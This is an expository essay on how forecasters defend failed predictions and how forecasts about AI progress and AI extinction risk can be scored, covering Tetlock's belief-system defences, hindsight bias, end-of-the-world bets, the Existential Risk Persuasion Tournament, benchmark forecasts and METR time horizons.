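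Kelly also checked the cases behind the reviews. Of Melton's five examples of groups that survived, two had disintegrated immediately, one had lost a large share of its members, and nobody could establish what had happened to another. Dawson had counted a Canadian group as a survivor although his own source described it as defunct. Kelly found that the most common outcome in the published cases was that the group ended. Groups that based their prophecy on a widely accepted authority such as the Bible did better than those that relied on one person's revelations.

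Part of this dispute is about what has to survive a failed prediction. Festinger and his colleagues wrote that the Millerite movement had virtually disappeared by the spring of 1845. Melton replied that there are several million Millerites today. Both statements can be defended, because the expectation that Christ would return in 1844 ended, while a church descended from the movement grew. Martin's group dissolved, but she went on receiving messages. A scholar who counts surviving groups will report more failures than one who counts surviving world views, and neither count measures how many people still believed the original prediction.

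The evidence still supports the claim that some committed people save a failed prophecy by reinterpreting it as a claim nobody can check, and that a few of them build lasting institutions around the new version. Nobody knows how common this is. There is little evidence that failure makes believers recruit harder. Researchers found that failed dates reduced recruitment by the Jehovah's Witnesses, who have predicted the end several times. Another essay, *Prophecy and Dissonance* (2009), criticizes scholars for reducing the whole theory to the claim about recruitment, but that claim made Martin's case famous.

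### Experts on three countries

Religious groups are a poor guide to how professional analysts behave. Philip Tetlock studied analysts directly in *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief-System Defenses* (1998). He had asked specialists on the Soviet Union, South Africa and Canada to forecast, several years ahead, whether the Communist Party would stay in power, whether white minority rule would last, and whether Quebec would secede. Once the outcomes were known, he asked them to reflect on their forecasts and rate a set of statements on a nine-point scale, with higher numbers meaning stronger agreement.

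Tetlock called the statements *belief-system defences*, because each lets a forecaster keep a theory after a forecast based on it has failed. Forecasters who had been wrong agreed with the statements much more than those who had been right.

| Average rating | Inaccurate forecasters | Accurate forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Background conditions changed | 6.9 | 3.7 |
| Wrong only on timing | 6.1 | 4.5 |
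| Politics is too unpredictable for forecasts to mean much | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| Confidence in own understanding, afterwards | 6.5 | 6.8 |

The fourth defence is that the predicted event almost happened. This defence depends on particular events, so Tetlock worded it separately for each country. Specialists who had expected the Communist Party to stay in power could say that the hardliners' coup of August 1991 nearly succeeded. Those who had expected white rule to last could say that South Africa would have gone differently without two unusual leaders, F. W. de Klerk and Nelson Mandela. Those who had expected Canada to break up could point to the 1995 referendum, in which Quebec voted against independence by 50.6% to 49.4%. For each country, specialists whose predictions had failed were more willing to believe that the predicted event had almost happened.

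The last row of the table is perhaps the most troubling. The two groups had made opposite forecasts, but after one turned out to be wrong, they were almost equally confident that they understood the forces at work. The defences seem to have kept the failed forecast from lowering the mistaken group's confidence much.

The samples were small, at most a few dozen specialists for each country, and dividing them by accuracy made the groups smaller still. More importantly, everyone who forecast the same country faced the same outcome, so the study covers three events, however many experts took part. A specialist who got one of them wrong may have been a good forecaster with bad luck. Someone who gave the Communist Party a 60% chance of staying in power would count as inaccurate but should not have needed to change their theory much.

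Tetlock also cautioned that a defence may be correct. The Quebec vote really was close, with about 54,000 votes out of some 4.7 million separating the sides. Nobody can rerun the 1991 coup with more competent plotters to see whether the Party would have survived. But his study shows that people judge such arguments by whether they need them. Accurate and inaccurate specialists on the Soviet Union had watched the same history, but they disagreed about whether something unforeseeable had interrupted it. Some of that disagreement could be legitimate, since their theories rested on different assumptions, but it is hard to believe that unforeseeable events affected only the forecasts that turned out wrong.

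In another study in the same article, Tetlock found the opposite habit. Experts tended to deny that history could have turned out differently when that possibility threatened their preferred explanation of the past. So a forecaster who expected Canada to stay together can say the referendum result was inevitable, while a rival who expected a breakup can say they were nearly right. In both studies, the tendency was stronger among people who liked simple explanations and firm answers.

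### Remembering what one expected

Forecasters who were right may also reinterpret the outcome in their favour, perhaps without noticing. Once people know an outcome, they tend to think it was more predictable than it was, which psychologists call *hindsight bias*.

In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), Baruch Fischhoff gave people a short account of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible outcomes. He didn't tell some readers how the war ended. He told the others that one of the four outcomes had happened, but the outcome varied by group, so most of them were given a false one. All of them then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the events described. Readers who weren't told the ending gave a British victory about a 34% chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. When Fischhoff asked another set of people to answer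 as if they did not know the ending, their estimates were still biased toward the ending they had been given.

Hindsight also distorts people's memories of their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's 1972 visits to Beijing and Moscow, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various events, and later asked them to recall their answers. For events they believed had happened, the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had written down.

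This makes a changed story weak evidence of bad faith. Martin may have knowingly changed hers when she said she had never really expected a physical rescue, or she may have come to remember it that way. But in December 1954 her followers were removing the metal from their clothes so they could board the saucers safely. Without a record from the time, no one could have corrected her.

### Two defences from AI

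Both kinds of AI forecaster have used Tetlock's defences. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who now warns that AI may escape human control, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. He thought deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Radiologists are still in demand. Steve Lohr reported in The New York Times (*Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon*, 2025) that the Mayo Clinic had increased its radiology staff by 55% since Hinton's forecast. Hinton told Lohr that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

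Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of large language models, published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022. He suggested that the gains from making neural networks bigger might already be running out, and argued that AI would need to combine these networks with symbolic methods, the explicit rules and programs of older AI. Over the next three years the models became far more capable. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), Marcus argued that this progress supported him, because the newest systems could write and run computer code, which is a symbolic tool. In Tetlock's terms, the background conditions had changed, because the systems that kept improving were no longer the kind he had said would stall.

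### Telling an update from an excuse

Neither man's explanation is absurd, and a reader can't tell from the wording alone whether it is an honest revision or an excuse. It helps to ask how much the failure should have lowered confidence in the theory. Suppose a forecaster is 70% confident in a theory and has predicted that some event will happen by the end of 2027. Before the deadline, the forecaster writes down how likely each result is if the theory is right and if it is wrong. The last column is calculated from those figures using Bayes' rule.

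| Result by the deadline | If the theory is right | If it is wrong | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event happens | 80% | 30% | 86% |
| It nearly happens | 15% | 10% | 78% |
| It clearly does not happen | 5% | 60% | 16% |

A near miss can leave the forecaster more confident than before, so "I was almost right" is sometimes a good argument, but only if the forecaster said in advance what would count as nearly happening. If people recorded only whether the event happened, the two lower rows merge into a 20% chance against a 70% chance, and confidence should fall to 40%.

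The timing defence, that the event will still come but late, is no reason to raise confidence in the theory back above 40%. The forecaster gave the event an 80% chance if the theory is right, which already allowed a 20% chance that it would come late or not at all.

A change in background conditions can completely excuse a miss, but only if it would have had much the same effect whichever theory was right. For example, a war that destroyed the world's most advanced chip factories would probably slow AI progress under either theory, so the miss would be no evidence either way. A sceptic whose forecast was upset by the same war would have to be excused too. Anyone who defends a miss by saying that forecasting is hopeless should stop claiming credit for earlier successes and make much less confident forecasts in future.

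This suggests a two-part test. Would the forecaster have accepted the same argument if it had counted against a success, or in favour of a rival? And does the explanation make a new prediction that could also turn out to be wrong, as Lakatos demanded? Miller's confession passes, because he gave up the claim. Edson's heavenly temple fails the second part, because no later event on earth could count against it. The dates in *AI 2027* have moved in both directions, and new figures were published with the changes, so others can at least see how large they were.

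Hinton's explanation is partly acceptable. He conceded that the broad forecast was wrong, which counts against him, and the narrower one about images can still be checked. But in 2016 he had already allowed for a delay by saying it might take ten years, and those ten years have passed. Another extension would need a new date and a reason.

To Marcus's credit, he had already recommended symbolic methods in the 2022 essay, so he did not invent the exception afterwards. His explanation also implies that neural networks working without such tools should have stalled, which others can check. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad without running code or using any other tools. That result counts against the explanation, and someone treating the explanation as a prediction would have to become less confident in it.

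## Predictions of extinction, conditional predictions and averted disasters

Hinton and Marcus had to explain their failed predictions because readers were there to notice them. If humans go extinct, nobody will be left to notice that the optimists were wrong, so on this question only the pessimists can be publicly shown to be wrong.

This also makes the scores misleading. Suppose the true chance of extinction by some date is 30%. A forecaster who says 30% has an expected Brier score of 0.21, and one who says zero has an expected score of 0.30. Lower scores are better, so the accurate forecaster should do better on average. But people can only compare the scores if extinction doesn't happen, and in that case the accurate forecaster scores 0.09 and the one who said zero scores a perfect 0.

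### Paying the pessimist first

Ordinary bets have the same problem, because a pessimist who wins a bet on the end of the world can't collect. In January 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Bryan Caplan, an economist who finds the fear of AI extinction fanciful, avoided this by agreeing that Caplan would pay first. Under the terms in Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he paid $100 at once, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI that doesn't share human aims has not ended the world by January 1, 2030.

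Caplan wins the bet if biological humans are still living on the surface of the Earth. Yudkowsky would therefore lose if AI took control but left some people alive, even if it killed most of humanity. Caplan also wins if someone in control of an AI destroys the world on purpose, but not if an AI that someone built and turned loose destroys it. The two men ruled out arguments that we live in a simulation or that an AI is deceiving us about our survival.

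The bet reveals less about either man's beliefs than it seems to, because the decision to accept it also depends on interest rates. Doubling money in 13 years is a return of about 5.5% a year above inflation, and Caplan described the bet as primarily one on real interest rates staying below that level. Suppose both men can save or borrow at 2% above inflation. The $200 due in 2030 was then worth about $155 in 2017, so the bet breaks even if the chance of repayment is 100/155, or about 65%. Yudkowsky should therefore accept if he puts the chance of doom above about 35%, and Caplan should accept if he puts it below that. Caplan's acceptance doesn't show whether his figure is 1% or 30%. Someone paying 20% above inflation on a credit card should take Yudkowsky's side even if certain that the world will survive, because at that rate the $200 was worth only about $19 in 2017.

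The bet also depends on Caplan trusting Yudkowsky to pay. If Caplan had been sure of survival but thought there was a 35% chance that Yudkowsky would never pay, he would have had nothing to gain. The terms partly cover this risk. If Yudkowsky dies, his main heir owes the debt, provided that person inherits more than $200 from him.

The pessimist also benefits from the $100 only if he spends it before the predicted end. If he sets money aside to repay the debt, he gains very little. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026), Caplan remarks that he has never met an AI pessimist who was borrowing heavily to enjoy the last years, as he thinks they should if they took their view seriously. That is a reasonable challenge to someone nearly certain of doom by 2030, but someone who puts the chance at 20% has, by their own estimate, an 80% chance of still being around to owe the money.

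Caplan's 2026 post announced a second bet, with Greg Colbourn, who received $250 and will owe $500, adjusted for inflation, on the same date. Because this bet had less than four years to run, the break-even chance of doom at a 2% interest rate is about 46%, so Colbourn's acceptance suggests more pessimism than Yudkowsky's did. But he may also have wanted publicity for his view. In the discussion under *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, which describes a larger bet of the same type, Colbourn explained that a smaller stake would not have had the same impact and that he had offered to go up to $250,000.

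Paying the pessimist first compensates him but doesn't give him a chance to be proved right. If Caplan collects in 2030, the result will favour someone who gave doom a 1% chance over someone who gave it 50% by only about 2 to 1.

### When the argument moves to the condition

Yudkowsky's claim that superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone is a conditional forecast, so it is void if nobody builds it. That is fair, but it means a writer can make a bold claim with little risk of being scored as wrong if the condition is unlikely. If a writer makes ten independent conditional forecasts, each with a condition that has a 10% chance of being met, on average only one will be scored, and there is a 35% chance that none will.

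A conditional prediction needs resolution criteria for its condition as well as its outcome. Suppose a company announces a superintelligence in 2029 and everyone is still alive in 2031. A pessimist can say that the system is not really superintelligent, or that the company did not use current methods because it used a new safety technique. After a disaster, a sceptic who expected developers to make AI safe by iteration can likewise say that the developers had not been fixing problems properly.

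Manifold's *If most of the economy becomes automated without us all dying*, a question on a play-money prediction market, makes the condition measurable by replacing "smarter-than-human AI" with a fall in the share of world income that goes to human labour. It asks whether Yudkowsky will then admit he was wrong, and traders put the chance that he will at 34%. Under Manifold's published rules, the question resolves No if he makes no clear admission within 24 months, and is void if every human dies in that time.

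A drawback of the substitution is that many specialised systems could automate most of the economy without any of them being what Yudkowsky means by superintelligence. He could then fairly say that his condition had not been met. The question also tests his candour, which is separate from whether his theory is right.

Readers can also mistake conditional forecasts for claims about cause. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) give the example of a forecaster who believes that mask mandates save lives but expects more Covid-19 deaths if there is a mandate, because governments are most likely to impose one when the epidemic is bad.

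The same could happen with a treaty restricting AI. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI proves very dangerous. Without a treaty, the risk of catastrophe is 30% if it does and 5% if it doesn't. A treaty would halve the risk in either case. Governments sign one 80% of the time if the danger is great and 10% of the time if it isn't. The chance of catastrophe is then about 11% if governments sign a treaty and 6% if they don't. A reader who compared those two forecasts would wrongly conclude that the treaty does harm.

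Karger and colleagues recommend asking what would happen if a government adopted the policy immediately and nothing else changed, then comparing the answer with a forecast for the world as it stands. This removes the confusion, but at most one of the two situations will occur, so nobody can resolve both forecasts.

### When people heed the warning

When the predicted flood did not come, Dorothy Martin's group said that their own light had averted it. Nobody could check that claim, but disasters do get averted, and a warning that people act on can look just like a false alarm.

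The year 2000 computer problem, or Y2K, is the standard example. To save storage, programmers wrote years with two digits, so some machines would read 2000 as 1900. FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report* (1999) quotes Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the US Senate's committee on the problem, as saying in June 1998 that he did not know whether it would be "a bump in the road" or set off a major world recession. Any outcome in that range would have been consistent with his statement.

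The United States spent about $100 billion preparing for Y2K, and January 2000 brought only small failures, such as late Medicare payments and double billing by some credit card companies. In *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem judged the spending necessary. The Australian economist Quiggin concluded in *The Y2K scare* (2005) that most of it was wasted. Both had a reputation at stake, because the committee had spent two years urging preparation and Quiggin had published sceptical articles in 1999.

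Calm among the well prepared can't settle this argument, because both sides expected it. They differ about everyone else.

| View | Well-prepared organisations | Unprepared organisations |
|---|---|---|
| The danger was real and repairs averted it | Few failures | Many failures |
| The danger was exaggerated | Few failures | Few failures |

Italy was the obvious test of whether Y2K preparation mattered, because its official Y2K body first met only in February 1999. A British group advised travellers to stay away from the country for five weeks around the new year. Little went wrong there, or in the many small firms that had made no preparations. The Senate committee found the calm abroad "somewhat surprising". It suggested that other countries had done more in the last two months of 1999 than anyone realised, and had learned from those that started earlier. The Conversation's *If you think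 the millennium bug was a hoax* adds that software companies had sent out repairs worldwide, which protected people who had done nothing themselves.

Quiggin replies that such borrowing doesn't fit the official account, in which organisations had to check vast numbers of devices. He also asks why Australia didn't borrow too. These are good points, but Italy had worked on its critical systems. Its experience is therefore evidence against the spending on everything else, but much weaker evidence of what would have happened if nobody had repaired the systems in banks and power stations.

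Quiggin's other argument concerns 1999. The consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35% of failures would come that year, partly because many organisations' financial year 2000 had already begun. No critical systems were reported to have failed, so Quiggin put the best estimate for 2000 at zero. Repairs could also explain some of the lack of reported failures, but they can't explain the results of the chip tests. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2% to 3% of the chips built into equipment to fail. Testing at the end of 1999 pointed to 0.001%, so the forecast was at least 2,000 times too high.

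A better record made in advance could have helped show whether a disaster had been prevented or the prediction had been wrong. It would have grouped organisations by how well prepared an outside checker found them to be, and given the expected number of failures in each group, allowing for repairs they would get from suppliers. If people who thought the danger was real had given a quiet January in Italy a 20% chance, and sceptics had given it 90%, a quiet January would have favoured the sceptics' view by 4.5 to 1. A company that repaired its payroll program could also have run an unrepaired copy on an isolated machine to see whether it failed after midnight.

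The Australian government accounted for its Y2K programme in 17 pages and did not compare costs with benefits. Quiggin, in *Y2K*, found 25 years later that hardly anyone had changed their mind.

Someone who expects safety rules to prevent AI disasters can make the same kind of record by predicting what harm will come from systems the rules don't cover. But this doesn't work for extinction, because a single developer outside the rules could also kill the people the rules protect.

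### Precursors and conditional trees

Since nobody can score the extinction forecast itself, the next best thing is to score its precursors, the events that should come first if a particular view is right. Choosing them is difficult. For their conditional trees, McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records on short-range questions. They asked each interviewee for events that were at least 10% likely and would greatly change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, then turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how they would revise their view of extinction if it did or did not happen.

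The researchers used these answers to calculate the value of information, which depends on how far a forecaster expects their belief to move once they learn whether a precursor happened. Suppose someone puts the chance of extinction at 10% and the chance of a certain precursor at 20%. They would move to 30% if it happened and to 5% if it didn't. These figures are consistent, because 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%, and the expected movement is 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5 = 8 percentage points. An event that would move them to 90% but has a one in a thousand chance of happening has an expected movement of only 0.16 points, so dramatic precursors are often poor choices.

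The most informative question, scoring 6.3% of the maximum possible value, was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and the response would be ineffectual. Another, at 3.6%, was whether by 2030 AI systems would shut people out of ordinary life in some country, for example by keeping at least 5% of voting-age citizens out of a national election. The best of ten popular questions from forecasting platforms scored 0.3%. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms. However, the scores come from a small sample of eight forecasters working quickly, and even the best question left most of the uncertainty unresolved. McCaslin and colleagues have since put four of the questions on Metaculus, where anyone can forecast the chance of extinction if each event happens and if it doesn't.

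A related study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the group behind the conditional trees, was less encouraging. It brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI and asked them to look for questions that would settle their disagreement by 2030. The concerned participants put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The institute reported that one of the best questions the participants found was expected to close about 5% of that gap, or one percentage point.

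The two camps' best questions also differed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group's were mostly about alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI doing visible harm. A sceptic who would change their mind only in response to harm should at least write down how much harm it would take, because otherwise they can raise the threshold after each incident.

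### Scoring forecasts against other forecasts

*Reciprocal scoring* doesn't need an outcome to score forecasts. An organiser recruits forecasters with good records, divides them into two teams that can't communicate, and pays each person according to how close their answer is to the other team's median. If everyone expects the others to work hard and report honestly, the best way to predict that median is to work out the true answer.

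Forecasters who are rewarded for matching each other could also win by all giving an answer that takes no research, such as zero. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who estimate how many people will die in pandemics over the next century and win a prize only if their answers match. If they know that one of them always does the research, and that anyone who did it would reach the same figure, the other two can match that person only by doing it too.

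The researchers tested reciprocal scoring on 1,284 members of the public, who forecast ten outcomes that would be known within a month, such as Covid-19 cases and oil prices. They promised one group prizes for the best Brier scores and another group prizes for the closest match to a panel of superforecasters. A control group could win prizes only by lottery. On the main measure, where a more negative number means smaller errors, the median was −0.53 for the Brier group, −0.52 for the reciprocal scoring group and −0.34 for the controls. On a secondary measure that used each person's full range of estimates, the reciprocal scoring group did slightly worse than the Brier group.

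This is good evidence for questions about next month, when a panel of superforecasters is likely to be close to the truth. On extinction the panel may share a blind spot, and the method would then reward people for sharing it too. In the researchers' model, a forecaster cares both about the truth and about the prize, and reports

f = (αt + πm)/(α + π),

where t is her own best estimate, m is what she expects the others to say, and α and π are the weights she gives to truth and prize. If she believes the risk is 20%, expects the others to say 1%, and gives the prize nine times the weight of the truth, she will report 2.9%. Karger and colleagues answer that she has no reason to expect a bias in people with strong track records. But nobody has a track record on events a century away.

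### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest test of these ideas ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 superforecasters and 89 experts about nuclear war, pandemics, AI and other dangers. Participants forecast alone, then argued in teams, and could win money for accuracy and for persuasive written reasons. For dates after 2030, the institute used reciprocal scoring. It asked participants for their own forecasts separately from their predictions of everyone else's, which gave them less reason to distort their own.

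The table gives the median estimates. The AI figures compare superforecasters with experts on AI and come from a post that Rose Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute. The totals cover experts in all the fields and come from the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000.

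| Event | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI by 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% |
| Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction from any cause by 2100 | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from any cause by 2100 | 20% | 9% |

The experts thought extinction from AI by 2100 about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. But if humanity survives to 2100, that outcome will hardly settle the disagreement, because the probability the superforecasters gave it was only 1.03 times the experts' (0.9962/0.97).

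Part of the disagreement was about whether advanced AI would arrive. In a follow-up survey, the institute asked participants to assume that AGI arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. Under the same assumption, the medians for extinction by 2200 were 3% and 7%. The experts' median was therefore six times the superforecasters' for 2100 but just over twice theirs for 2200, which suggests that the groups disagreed about how soon the danger would come as well as how great it was.

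All these numbers may be skewed by who took part and how the questions were worded. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes extinction risk unusually seriously. When the institute surveyed the public, people who answered in odds, such as one in a million, gave estimates about six orders of magnitude lower than people who answered in percentages. Wording probably affects experts and superforecasters less, but nobody had tested how much less.

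Participants who were better at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of AI experts on that measure put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.24%, though they were only five people. Hadshar cautions that superforecasters scored higher than experts on the measure because they were better at predicting one another. Superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts, and the two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts' answers.

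Few participants changed their minds during four months of argument. Those most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suspect that this is because participants looked for confirmation where they ran little risk of embarrassment. That is possible, but someone who sincerely expected danger only from much more powerful systems would make the same forecasts.

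By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* describes how both groups had underestimated AI progress. On four questions, three about benchmark scores and one about the International Mathematical Olympiad, the experts had given the actual results an average chance of 24.6% and the superforecasters 9.7%. Multiplying the forecasts across the four questions gives a ratio of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. The true ratio is much smaller because all four results depended on how fast AI was improving. If they amount to a single observation, it is about 3 to 1. These results also concern only the speed of progress, and someone who predicts that correctly can still misjudge the danger.

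The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50. It actually cost $7.50. The two groups were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions. Both were much more accurate than the public, but the typical individual in either group did no better than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change or that trends would continue.

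The institute had hoped to use short-range accuracy to judge whose long-range views to trust, but the correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-range risks were all close to zero. The record so far therefore supports neither the more worried participants nor the more sceptical ones. The analysis could have missed a modest correlation, because it had only 38 questions, many of them about slow-moving trends or unlikely events that did not happen.

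The next group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on superintelligence, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. A yes will favour the experts by 9 to 1, and a no will favour the superforecasters by about 1.1 to 1.

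## Claims about AI capabilities

Claims about what AI systems can do resolve much sooner than claims about extinction, and both sides can check the result whichever way they resolve. Many refer to a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with an agreed way of marking the answers, so scoring them doesn't require agreement on what counts as intelligence. Some are still hard to score, usually because something happens to the benchmark before the resolution date.

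### What 421 people expected of 2025

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest invited people to forecast eleven measures of AI progress for the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, analysed the answers of 421 forecasters, most of whom came from AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. Nearly three-quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

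While the survey was open, OpenAI announced a much stronger model called o3. The starting values below include its scores where it had any.

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning problems (1 = human expert baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking contest tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
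| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Forecasters predicted about half the actual revenue and three times the actual public concern. They overestimated scores on SWE-bench and underestimated them on Cybench. All the models Epoch AI had run on SWE-bench had together solved 87% of its problems, and the median forecast required a single model to solve more than that. On Cybench, some forecasters reasoned that companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores, which is a prediction about what companies will publish rather than what models can do.

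Part of the revenue miss came from the question's outdated baseline. AI Digest used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the true total at the end of the year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecaster expected revenue to grow 3.4 times, which would give about $22 billion from the correct baseline, so the old figure explains perhaps 40% of the error. The rest came from underestimating growth, which was almost fivefold.

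The FrontierMath forecast appears to be the best in the table partly because of luck. The starting score came from OpenAI's own test of o3 and the final one from Epoch AI's, on which o3 had scored at most 18.7%. On Epoch AI's tests alone, the score rose 22 points over the year, while the median forecaster expected 16. The median also combined forecasts made before o3, which were about 30% too low, with forecasts made afterwards, which were about 10% too high.

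The other four questions asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. It raised them for cybersecurity (median forecast 60%), autonomy (65%), and chemical and biological weapons (30%). The average Brier score of these three forecasts was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for forecasting 50% each time. The fourth question, on persuasion, had no answer because OpenAI dropped that category in April 2025.

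Many forecasters also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. About 87% of the ranges for SWE-bench contained the result, but only 58% of those for revenue did. Each percentage depends on a single outcome, so this is only weak evidence that forecasters misjudged their uncertainty about revenue.

In the survey discussed in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, forecasters were about right on benchmarks, and those who expected human-level machine intelligence after 2030 did just as well as the rest. The results therefore don't show that it is on track for 2030, the forecasters' median date, which the paper remarks would be the naive reading. Someone can expect test scores to rise quickly whether or not they think this brings such machines much closer, so the survey can't show which view is right.

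The same post announced a 2026 survey, which closed on January 25 and covers benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up research. Its questions run to the end of the year, so there are no results yet.

### The Barnett-Besiroglu bet

In April 2022, Barnett and Besiroglu, who later criticized Yudkowsky and Soares, offered a bet to people who thought extremely dangerous AI might be three to seven years away. *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* listed seven events, and the two bet that no more than one would happen by the deadline. They offered even odds for a deadline of January 1, 2026, or three to one in their favour for January 1, 2030. Tomás B. took the first bet, with $500 on each side, and Nathan Helm-Burger took the second, putting up $1,500 against their $500.

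| Event | What happened |
|---|---|
| Over 80% in every subject of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | GPT-4 averaged 86.4% in March 2023, which left individual subjects in doubt |
| A training run using over 10³⁰ operations or $1 billion of hardware | Unclear, because companies disclose too little |
| Over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | Met |
| Over 80% on the hardest programming problems in APPS | Apparently met |
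| A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Met in July 2025 |
| A robot that reliably does the dishes at near human speed | Apparently not met |
| Tesla's self-driving software makes under one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Apparently not met |

Nobody formally resolved the list, because Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December 2023. MATH and the Olympiad would have been enough for them to lose. Betting against a set of events can be a bad bet even when each event is unlikely. If the seven events were independent and each had a 23% chance, two or more would happen about half the time.

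Barnett's worst mistake was relying on other people's descriptions of MATH as very difficult instead of reading the test himself. In June 2022, Google's Minerva model scored over 50%, up from a previous record of 6.9%. He downloaded the problems and found that most needed little more than putting numbers into a formula. The old record came from a version of GPT-2, a small model even by the standards of the time, so the low score was weak evidence of how hard the problems were.

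The wording of the conditions also caused problems. One required 80% in *every* MMLU subject, so a single subject with enough errors in its answer key could keep the condition unmet forever. When Britain announced a £900 million supercomputer, a reader suggested that it might trigger the billion-dollar condition. Barnett replied that the money had to be spent on a single training run, an interpretation that the detailed criteria support better than the headline does. He also regretted carelessly setting the threshold in 2022 dollars. The rules excluded results from models trained on the test questions, and readers later disagreed about whether this had happened with MATH.

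One reader asked whether the robot had to wash the dishes or only load a dishwasher. Another imagined a room-sized machine of magnets, foam and wind tunnels that would meet the condition without any intelligence. In a dispute, Barnett and Besiroglu planned to ask the paper or video's first author whether the system qualified, which would have let the robot's builder grade it. The driving condition named only Tesla and required Tesla to publish its error rates, so it excluded a rival's much better car and any Tesla whose error rates stayed private.

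Even without these flaws, the bet would have done little to settle the original dispute. The post that prompted it put the chance of dangerous AI within three to seven years at more than 30%. A commenter pointed out that someone could believe that and still sensibly refuse an even bet on two of these events, because an even bet is worth taking only at a probability above 50%. Barnett thought he would probably lose the 2030 version but took it because he needed only a 25% chance of winning for it to be worthwhile. After conceding, he reported that his median date for AI that radically transforms human life had moved from about 2070 to 2047, which was still much later than the dates his opponents feared.

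The Manifold market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* stayed open after both men had conceded the bet, and in February 2025 traders still gave them an 8% chance of winning on its literal terms. Matthew Barnett had suggested this could happen if people stopped publishing results on the benchmarks in the bet.

### How to compute a time horizon

Percentages on a test are hard to interpret, so *AI 2027* and many later forecasts use METR's time horizon, which expresses ability as a length of task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled people to attempt tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable human times, it uses an estimate. An AI system then tries each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes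 and failures. In the notation of METR (2026), with the logarithms rearranged, the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). For a system with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, that comes to 3 hours if β is 1, but only about 1.2 hours if β is 0.6. A claim about "the time horizon" therefore has to give the success rate.

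The 12 hours in a 12-hour horizon are how long the tasks take a person, and the AI usually works much faster. A 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that the AI can replace an employee for 12 hours, because the people METR timed were new to the code and the tasks were unusually tidy.

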